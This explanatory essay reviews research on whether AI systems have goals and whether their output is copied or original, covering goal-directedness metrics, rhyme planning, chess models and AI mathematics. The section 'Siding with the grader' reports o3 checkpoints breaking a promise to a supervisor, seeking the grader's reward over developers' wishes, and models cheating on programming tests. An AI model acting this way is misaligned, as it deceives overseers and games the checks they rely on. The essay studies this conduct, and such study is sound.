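Searle would deny that such products have a function in their own right because, according to *Artificial Intelligence and its evil twin, Darwinism*, he thinks only a mind can make something that has a function. On this view, if one biologist says that a bird's wings are for flying and another says they are for displaying decorative feathers, neither is closer to the truth, whereas engineers can state as fact what an aeroplane's wings are for. But even if nothing in nature has a function, a bird with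 working wings does not merely imitate flight.

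## Tests for goals inside language models

Experiments can partly answer whether AI systems have goals, and researchers have developed several kinds of tests since 2024. Some tests measure how well a goal explains what a system does. Others look for the goal in a network's internal activity and try to change it.

### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Taking Dennett's intentional stance means attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better predictions that assume a particular goal are than random guesses.

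In the simplest example, a mouse in the middle of a grid sees cheese either to its left or to its right. Someone who knows nothing about mice would give each direction a probability of 1/2. Someone who assumes that the mouse wants the cheese would expect it to go towards the cheese more often, but even a hungry mouse makes mistakes. The method therefore considers every possible success rate. For each rate, it makes the most random prediction that matches it, which is why the name includes "maximum entropy". It then keeps the prediction that best fits the mouse's behaviour.

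For a single decision, the score is

MEG = average of [log *p* − log(1/*n*)]

where *p* is the probability that the best prediction gave to what the mouse actually did, *n* is the number of available actions, and the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, so the average of log *p* is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guesses it is log 1/2 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

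MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on simulated agents crossing a small grid beside a cliff. The score fell toward zero as the agents made more random moves. It also fell when the target area grew, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent was trying to get there.

The measure needs an outcome other than the system's own actions. Otherwise anything that follows a fixed rule would get the highest possible score, since its goal could be described as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would not be very informative. An observer could instead choose an outcome such as whether an agent's program passes its tests. But the score may be misleadingly low if the observer picks the wrong outcome. For example, a mouse looking for a way out of the grid might score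 almost nothing if the observer measures how directed it is toward reaching cheese.

A high score does not show that the system represents the goal either, because a thermostat that reliably turns on the boiler when the room is cold would also score high.

### How fully a model uses its abilities

MEG also confuses lack of effort with lack of ability. A mouse with poor eyesight that finds the right direction only 60 percent of the time scores just 0.02, even if it is trying as hard as it can. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid this by measuring ability separately. They define

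goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

By this measure the short-sighted mouse scores 1, because 60 percent is the best it can do.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10 percent, so it needs several to get a good estimate. The researchers first asked each model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks a model with those errors would choose if it took as much care in the full task as it had with the single block.

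Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, the simulation reaches 17, and the model's real towers average 16. The model's goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.5, meaning it gained half of the extra height over random blocks that its abilities could have given it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to estimate heights as one step in a larger task than when that was the whole task. The growing length of the text did not explain the decline. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to build two towers of similar height, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't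 matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did worse than it was capable of doing.

The models did better at persisting through interruptions. In another task, the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and added irrelevant Wikipedia passages to a fifth of its replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still built almost as well as their abilities allowed.

A low score on this measure is weak evidence that a model has no goal, because developers also train models to finish quickly and keep their answers short, which may compete with measuring blocks carefully. Everitt and colleagues measure only how models pursue a goal assigned in the prompt. The models they tested are also much less capable than current agents.

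### A model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal activity of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run. The model moved through a grid one step at a time toward a goal square. It saw the whole grid as text and reasoned in writing before each move.

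On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves were the best available, compared with 78.7 percent on 15 by 15 grids. It made no wrong moves on open grids, but in the most maze-like ones only 66.6 percent of its moves were the best available. Rotating the grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, so the model was responding to where the goal was, not just favouring certain directions.

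When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that this comes from the model's training, because keys usually mean progress in games. Something besides the assigned goal evidently influenced the model's moves.

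The researchers tested whether the model represented the grid by using a probe, a small separate network that learns to read information from another network's activity. Using the model's activity just before it began to reason, the probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 percent of the squares. Its results for walls were imprecise, but on average it placed both the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, even on the largest grids.

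When the researchers checked the model's moves against this decoded map, an average of 82.5 percent were the best available on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the map. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the goal but mistaken about where things were. Some of those moves probably matched the map by luck, though, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also fit the real grid better than the decoded map, at about 87 percent, so the probe recovered at best an imprecise version of the information that guided them.

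Another probe used the model's internal activity to predict its next moves. With activity from before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. With activity from after the reasoning, it predicted the next move much more accurately but longer sequences less accurately.

A probe can find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used what the probe found, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing it in every layer at the grid tokens is close to showing the model a different grid. When they changed single layers at the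 tokens where the probe had decoded the map, the moves stayed the same, so it remains uncertain whether the decoded map guides them.

The study also covers only one model and an easy kind of maze. When the researchers hid part of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, and so did the far stronger GPT-5.1. They left this version for later work because they could not tell whether the failures came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness.

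### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Experiments on poetry provide better evidence that models use the outcomes they represent. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought.

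Instead, they found activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed more than the last word, since the comparison with a starving animal disappeared too. They also inserted activity for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 percent of the time. One line about a peaceful night became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans.

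Claude 3.5 Haiku is a trained assistant, so its planning may come from the later stages of training. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models, including base models. They averaged each model's activity for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activity at the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "wing", one model normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

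To check whether the earlier words in a line prepared for its rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the final word, then had the model complete what was left. It produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance would predict, even though the line it had to rhyme with was gone. They found similar preparation in answers to questions, where steering a model from "eye" toward "heart" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before it reached the noun. Base models showed these effects too, though later training tended to strengthen them.

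It is less clear how far ahead small models prepare. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, steering the rhyme changed the words in the middle of the line more than random variation did, but that this was not the case in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. Maar and colleagues found weaker signs of planning in models with as few as 1 billion.

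Models also differ in how they store the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used a probe to read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in the largest models of three families. But when they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, only Google's Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme, up to 63 percent of the time. The other models kept getting the rhyme from the last word of the first line instead of the copy the probe had found at the line break. The maze study's decoded map could likewise be a copy that the model doesn't use.

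"Rabbit" fits the definition of a represented goal, because the network encoded an outcome and used it to choose the words leading up to it. A sceptic could say that the model was only predicting how such a poem would end, but the difference between predicting an ending and aiming for it is small when the model is also writing the poem, because the prediction helps bring the ending about. A stronger test would be to force an awkward word into the middle of the line and see whether the model still found a way to reach "rabbit". Even then, the goal would last for only one line and would come from the request for a rhyming couplet.

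### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning might give a model a goal that nobody intended. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. The model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. As in outcome devaluation experiments with rats, they taught the model something new away from the task and then checked whether its behaviour changed. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks at all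 costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership wanted, never an AI system acting on it, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The models they used were saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without the usual safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then needs that tool to finish a programming task. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

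| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it received any of the documents. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though it also learned that OpenAI's leadership would prefer it to finish the task. In a second test, where the model has an incentive to falsify a report, the late version was again much more sensitive to the grader than the early one.

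Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 programming tests, later versions followed the grader's preferences more overall, though the increase was uncertain on some tests. Training made comparatively little difference when users' preferences conflicted with the leadership's and no grader was involved. This is evidence against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that would have made them more responsive to everyone's preferences.

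The method also worked reasonably well on models whose aims the researchers already knew. They trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right aim, with the weakest results for the model trained to please users. It also gave higher scores to two models that another group's training had led to cheat on programming tests. In one of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

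All the evidence about o3 comes from one training run, and most of the tests are short programming tasks. The versions tested are not the o3 that the public used. But there are signs of something similar in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which counteracting the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training. Unlike the maze study's map, this representation clearly affected what the model did.

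Pleasing the grader is hard to classify as either the model's own goal or an assigned one. The developers chose the grader and the rewards, so they helped produce the goal. But they intended the grader's approval as a means of getting good work, and nobody asked the model to put that approval ahead of the developers' wishes. A pupil who learns at school to care only about marks has acquired a goal that the teachers did not intend, and most people would call it the pupil's own. Jaeger and the other biologists would not say the same of the model's goal, because the model does not maintain itself and has nothing to lose if its marks are low.

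The experiment also does not show why the late version sided with the grader. That version might seek approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because they cannot distinguish them with their method.

### The objection that goals depend on the observer

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They argue, in part, that goals have no definite boundaries. A mouse running toward cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. It might want the cheese now or be content to eat it tomorrow. All of these descriptions fit the same run, and they can always be made more detailed.

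Another difficulty is that real agents respond to one another. If two mice are competing for the same cheese and one walks away, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, while the first may be reasoning about the second in the same way. The calculations soon become too large to carry out, so a practical measure has to assume that agents don't interact like this.

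Rajcic and Søgaard do not think that looking inside a system solves the problem of identifying its goals. Two systems could pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate the difficulty, they trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two sorting tasks, then trained a classifier to tell which task a network had learned from its internal numbers, but the classifier did no better than chance.

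This experiment is weak evidence against the studies of language models. The small networks only sorted data points, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. The classifier also had to find a code shared by hundreds of separately trained networks, but the rhyme researchers only had to find how one network represented "rabbit", and they confirmed their finding by changing the poem.

The problem of boundaries is more serious, but experiments can reduce it. Someone who wants to know whether a mouse is after cheese in general can offer it a different cheese. Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they set the grader's wishes against the leadership's. They ruled out the simple explanation that the late version was doing what it believed its developers wanted. They did not identify the model's exact goal, and they acknowledge that some influence they did not test might matter more than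 the grader. People's goals have vague boundaries too. A traveller can clearly want to go somewhere without knowing whether they want to see Lisbon or just get some sun.

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a measure depends on the observer's choices, such as which outcomes to consider, but anyone who repeated the promise test with the same copies should get about 87 percent for one and 9 percent for the other, whatever they thought about goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations with several agents, which would also help with the problem of the two mice.

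### Base models, assistants and agents

If having a goal only means consistently acting toward an outcome, then AI agents have goals, because they can recover from errors and keep working toward a result over many steps. Trained assistants also pursue the goals that users give them, though in the block-building experiments they did not always use their full abilities. A base model can steer a line toward a rhyme, but it doesn't reliably pursue what a user wants.

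There is good evidence that both base models and assistants represent goals, at least for the few words leading up to a rhyme. The evidence about agents concerns larger goals but is less direct. The maze study found a rough map and signs of a plan, but did not establish that the model used them. The grader experiment showed that changing a model's beliefs about what earns reward can change what it does. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, that result is evidence about belief more than desire. A test of desire would have to make the grader's approval worthless to the model and see whether the model stopped seeking that approval.

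None of these experiments gives reason to think that a base model has a goal of its own. An assistant may have lasting aims, such as being helpful, that do not come from the current user, but its developers assigned them. The late version of o3 is the best candidate here for having its own goal, if a goal that training produced unintentionally can count as the model's own.

Intention requires a commitment that guides later choices, and evidence of such commitments is more limited. Gemini 1.5 Pro noted that it should take more measurements but didn't, so the note does not look much like an intention. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues selected as an example, the late version of o3 planned to promise that it would never use the tool and then to use it anyway, and it did both. This plan settled two later actions in advance, which is close to what Bratman means by an intention, but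 one selected transcript cannot show how often this happens. Bratman also expects an agent's intentions to be consistent with one another. Researchers could test for this by giving an agent two attractive plans that it cannot carry out together, letting it choose one, and checking whether it stops preparing for the other.

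## Tests of whether AI output is copied or worked out

Finding a goal inside a system doesn't show whether its output is imitation, so that has to be tested separately. A model that chooses its rhyme before writing the line, for example, could still have copied the whole couplet from a book. People who call AI output imitation can mean that the system copies text, recombines familiar patterns, or learned from human examples.

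### What would count against each charge

If an AI system correctly answers a question that nobody had answered when it was trained, that is evidence that it didn't copy, because there was no existing answer to repeat. Sometimes systems do copy. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, describes an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones, probably because the older problems were in its training data.

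A system that recombines familiar patterns produces something new, but it combines the pieces because they usually go together, whether or not they suit the problem. One test for this is to change a familiar problem so that the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. In an example that Mitchell takes from researchers at Apple, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. In a school exercise, "but 5 of them" usually signals a subtraction, so a system that follows the pattern will answer 185. Solving such problems counts against the claim that a system's output is merely copied. All the models the Apple researchers tested did substantially worse on the changed problems than on the originals.

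The broadest objection to AI output is that the system learned from human examples. Every language model did, but this is a criticism only if a system that learns from examples can do no more than the examples contain. A system that learned from people and then outperformed all of them would be evidence against that assumption. So would a system that acquired the same skill without human examples, since its results could not have come from them.

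### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games to learn from. Its developers gave it the rules and a score at the end of each game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

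1. A neural network takes in the position, assigns a probability to each move and estimates the final score. Its numbers are random at first, so its early guesses are worthless.
2. A search program uses these guesses to try out continuations, concentrating on moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
3. AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
4. After the game, a training program adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimated scores closer to the actual result.

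The network does learn by imitation in the last step, but it imitates the result of AlphaZero's own search. The search looks further ahead than the network's first guess, so it usually gives the network something better to copy.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program that people had refined by hand. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

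During training, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings people play most often. Someone who saw only its games might easily have concluded that it had copied the openings from grandmasters. Resemblance to human work is therefore weak evidence of copying, at least where some answers are better than others.

AlphaZero pursued the goal of winning without imitating anyone, but that goal did little to broaden its abilities. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

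### A model that outplays the people it predicts

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied nearly the opposite case, models that learned only from human games and received no reward for winning. They trained small language models, called ChessFormer, to predict the next character in written records of games from the website Lichess. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

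Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, set to three different levels. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. This was a clear improvement on even the best players they had learned from, since a player with a 200-point lead can expect roughly three-quarters of the points in a match. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

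The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move with the probability it predicts that a person would play it. Near 0, it almost always plays the move with the highest predicted probability.

Suppose ten players face the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six make three different mistakes, two players to each. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned from them finds the best move 40 percent of the time. Near 0, it plays the best move every time, because more players chose that move than any single mistake. If one player knows openings and another knows endings, the model can also play both well.

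Voting removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player. If six of the ten players make the same mistake, a model at a temperature near 0 will make it every time. Zhang and colleagues think this explains why one model failed to improve. A player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes additional scattered mistakes, but scattered mistakes don't fully account for the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves also varied less in common positions, which left less for voting to correct.

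The models cannot have been copying whole games, since most positions after about the fifteenth move are unique. They learned only from human examples, yet some outplayed the people whose games they learned from, even though their training never rewarded winning. The improvement therefore required neither a goal of winning nor freedom from human examples. But the researchers, who were interested in strong play, chose the sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues also stress that averaging out errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

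### Whether rewards add abilities

Most models that solve mathematics problems have learned first from human text and then from rewards for correct answers. The rewards might teach a model new methods, as rewards did with AlphaZero, or only make it use methods from human text more consistently.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out which by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then for that problem

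pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. On a single attempt, the base model has a 10 percent chance of solving A and a 2 percent chance of solving B. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90 percent of the time but never solves B.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, 1 attempt | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Rewarded model, 1 attempt | 90% | 0% | 45% |
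| Base model, 128 attempts | over 99% | 92% | 96% |
| Rewarded model, 128 attempts | over 99% | 0% | 50% |

The rewarded model is far better on one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it has enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than the version trained with rewards. In another experiment, training raised a model's success rate on a single attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but the share of problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that the rewards made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but did not teach them new ways of reasoning.

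With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the models' working on some of the hardest problems. In one set, the base model had solved 25 problems, but only rarely, and for 24 of them at least one solution was valid throughout. So the base model wasn't just guessing, though a high pass@k does not rule out that some solutions were in its training text.

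Learning from examples added more to a model's abilities than learning from rewards did. A small model trained on a stronger model's solutions solved many problems that its base model could not solve even with many attempts. This is a reason not to treat learning from examples as a lesser way to acquire an ability.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes the claim that rewards add nothing new. It argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model when developers organise the training problems into a curriculum. Yue and colleagues had already limited their conclusion to the methods of the time. They left open whether much more training would change the result, and suggested that models might learn more from tasks in which they act, see what happens and act again. The models they tested were also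 far smaller than the leading models of 2026.

The distinction between adding an ability and making one reliable is also less clear on long tasks. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps. A base model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the proof about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If rewards raise its success rate on each step to 99 percent, it will complete the proof about once in seven attempts. The base model could produce the proof in principle, but in practice only the rewarded model would.

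### Mathematics that nobody had done before

In 2026 AI systems settled several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer. One of them was Paul Erdős's 1946 question of how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart.

Erdős arranged the points in a square grid. In a grid, a point 5 squares along a row is as far away as a point 3 squares across and 4 up. A point well inside the grid therefore has twelve others exactly 5 squares away, but only four that are 1 square away. If the grid is shrunk until 5 squares measure one unit, all the pairs at that distance become pairs one unit apart. With a well-chosen distance, the number of these pairs grows slightly faster than the number of points, *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large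 enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture by constructing larger and larger sets of n points in which at least n^(1+ε) pairs are one unit apart, for a fixed ε. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) verified and simplified the proof in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. In one version, ε is only about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed value above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

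The model cannot have copied this proof, because none existed, and most experts believed the conjecture. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later arrived at the same central idea without internet access. The proof's correctness also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of AI. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in the proof-checking language Lean that assumes only two earlier theorems.

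It is harder to decide whether the model recombined familiar patterns. Timothy Gowers, who wrote the *Remarks* with eight other mathematicians, observes that many of the necessary ideas were already in the literature, and suspects that an expert would have needed only a few hints to find the proof. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group of suitable experts could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying this one, but that nobody had a reason to assemble them. She also notes that the model's paper fails to cite closely related work. Mathematicians would assume that a human author who left out this work had not known about it, but they can't assume the same of a model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it.

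Will Sawin explains why the proof was nevertheless hard to find. One can treat the points of Erdős's grid as numbers in a particular number system. The obvious next step is to try another system of the same general kind, but this only reproduces Erdős's result, so there is no sign that changing the system could help. The model instead used an endless sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using systems of limited complexity and found none. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but found the idea "very scary" because such attempts often fail.

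Sawin's explanation is the best evidence that the model did more than follow a familiar pattern, because the familiar pattern did not work here. Arul Shankar, who read the model's written reasoning, reports that it tried many ideas quickly and then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. He concludes that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Gowers and Shankar may not disagree much, because a proof can consist mostly of known ideas and still be original in how it uses them. Counting such a proof as imitation would mean counting much of human mathematics as imitation too.

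Two months later, an AI model helped refute the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns rules that move every point of a space, using formulas that only add and multiply coordinates. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this quantity is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the move.

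In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with the proof checker Isabelle. They write that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. The model could not have copied the counterexample, because nobody had one. But the credit to Mathew leaves it less clear how much the model did unaided than with the unit distance problem, where Gowers says nobody intervened once the model had the problem.

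People gave both systems a problem to solve, so neither result is evidence of intelligence without goals. Sutton, who conceded that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, could accept both results. They do count against the view that original work requires a goal of one's own. The unit distance model had to choose its own approach, but there is no sign that it had the goal of answering Erdős's question before people gave it the problem.

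Successes like these don't show how often the systems fail. Wood points out that AI has many times claimed to have a proof and been wrong, and Daniel Litt notes that the best autonomous results have come from running AI on whole lists of problems, of which it solved some. These failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the systems, but they don't make the successful proofs any more likely to be copies.

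### Failures on easy questions

Models that solve research problems still make mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

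*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with questions in groups of four, each made up of an original and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt, and each got at least one right answer in every group. But when a model had to be right consistently to get credit for a group, the five averaged only 85.8 percent.

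Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, and whose errors are independent, will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97^4). The exam also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in testing. Even so, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, earned credit for only 92.4 percent of the groups, and most people would expect nearly perfect results from a system that can prove theorems.

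Kelly and colleagues set almost the opposite standard from Yue and colleagues. Under pass@k, a model succeeds if one of its many attempts is right, whereas on the exam it gets no credit if it is right only some of the time. A model can therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other. If it solves a problem once by valid reasoning, it must have some way of solving it, and later failures show only that it doesn't always use it.

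Mitchell argues that we can learn about the kind of intelligence AI has from such failures. She uses the term "jagged intelligence" for a mixture of excellent abilities and surprising failures on similar problems. A person's skill at one task usually predicts their skill at related ones, so an examiner can learn a lot about a student from a few questions, but much less about a model.

This unevenness gives some support to the claim that models recombine familiar patterns, but only for certain kinds of failure. If a model solves a problem and then fails when irrelevant words are added, it was probably relying on the problem's usual form. If it miscounts the steaming mugs, it may have misread the picture. The exam's variations mix several kinds of change, so we can't tell from a low consistency score which kind of failure caused it.

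### Whether missing goals explain the failures

Mitchell suggests a deeper cause for the uneven results. People actively look for information, are curious, and care about the consequences of what they do, she writes, whereas a language model has no body and no desires of its own. She thinks the results are evidence that drives and bodies matter to intelligence.

The results of Humanity's First Exam fit poorly with the explanation that models fail because they do not care about the answer. Every question gives a model the same kind of goal, to answer correctly, so a model that did not care should make careless mistakes with text as well as with pictures. Yet 73 percent of the wrong answers were on questions of visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less on these than on questions about text and symbols. The percentage depends partly on how many questions involve pictures,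 but a model that still miscounts the mugs in a picture after reasoning for longer seems to have a problem with perception.

Some of the other failures may have more to do with goals. In the block-building experiments by Everitt and colleagues, models measured less carefully than they could have, and encouragement improved one model's results. A model might similarly misread a simple instruction because it stops checking too soon. That would be a failure to pursue an assigned goal fully, and better training might correct it without giving the model any desires of its own. Yue and colleagues found that models succeeded more often on single attempts after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with this because the rewards came from an automatic check.

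Having a goal does not prevent narrow or brittle performance either. AlphaZero's chess network could not play Go. Mitchell describes a network, trained on photographs to recognise skin cancer, that was more likely to classify a growth as malignant if the picture contained a ruler, because rulers often appeared in its training photographs of malignant growths. A stronger desire to find cancers would not have corrected this, because the network needed pictures in which rulers and cancer did not go together.

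An animal gets many such examples because it can pick things up and look at them from different angles. Mitchell may therefore be right that actively seeking information makes intelligence more even. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model the same pictures and letting only one zoom in or ask for another view. If that copy made fewer mistakes, they could then compare a version instructed to look more closely with one that learned to do so unprompted. Only a difference between those two would suggest that it matters where the goal of looking came from.

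## How people judge work they believe has no intention behind it

Most people who call AI output imitation are relying on their impression of a poem or picture they knew an AI system had made, and have not tested it for copying. Knowing the source may have changed that impression, which would make it weaker evidence about the work itself. Psychologists measure this influence by showing people the same work under different labels.

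### The same work under different labels

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, showed 149 people 30 pictures that an AI program had made. Each picture was randomly labeled "human-created" or "AI-created". Participants rated the pictures from 1 to 5 on four questions, and gave higher ratings on all four to pictures labeled "human-created".

| What participants rated | Difference (*d*) | Chance that the human-labelled average is higher |
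|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.17 | 55% |
| Beauty | 0.22 | 56% |
| Profundity | 0.47 | 63% |
| Worth in money | 0.61 | 67% |

The middle column divides the difference between the average ratings by how much ratings vary. The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen participant's average for human-labelled pictures is higher than another participant's average for AI-labelled pictures. If labels made no difference, this would be 50%. The percentages are approximate because they assume that ratings follow a bell curve.

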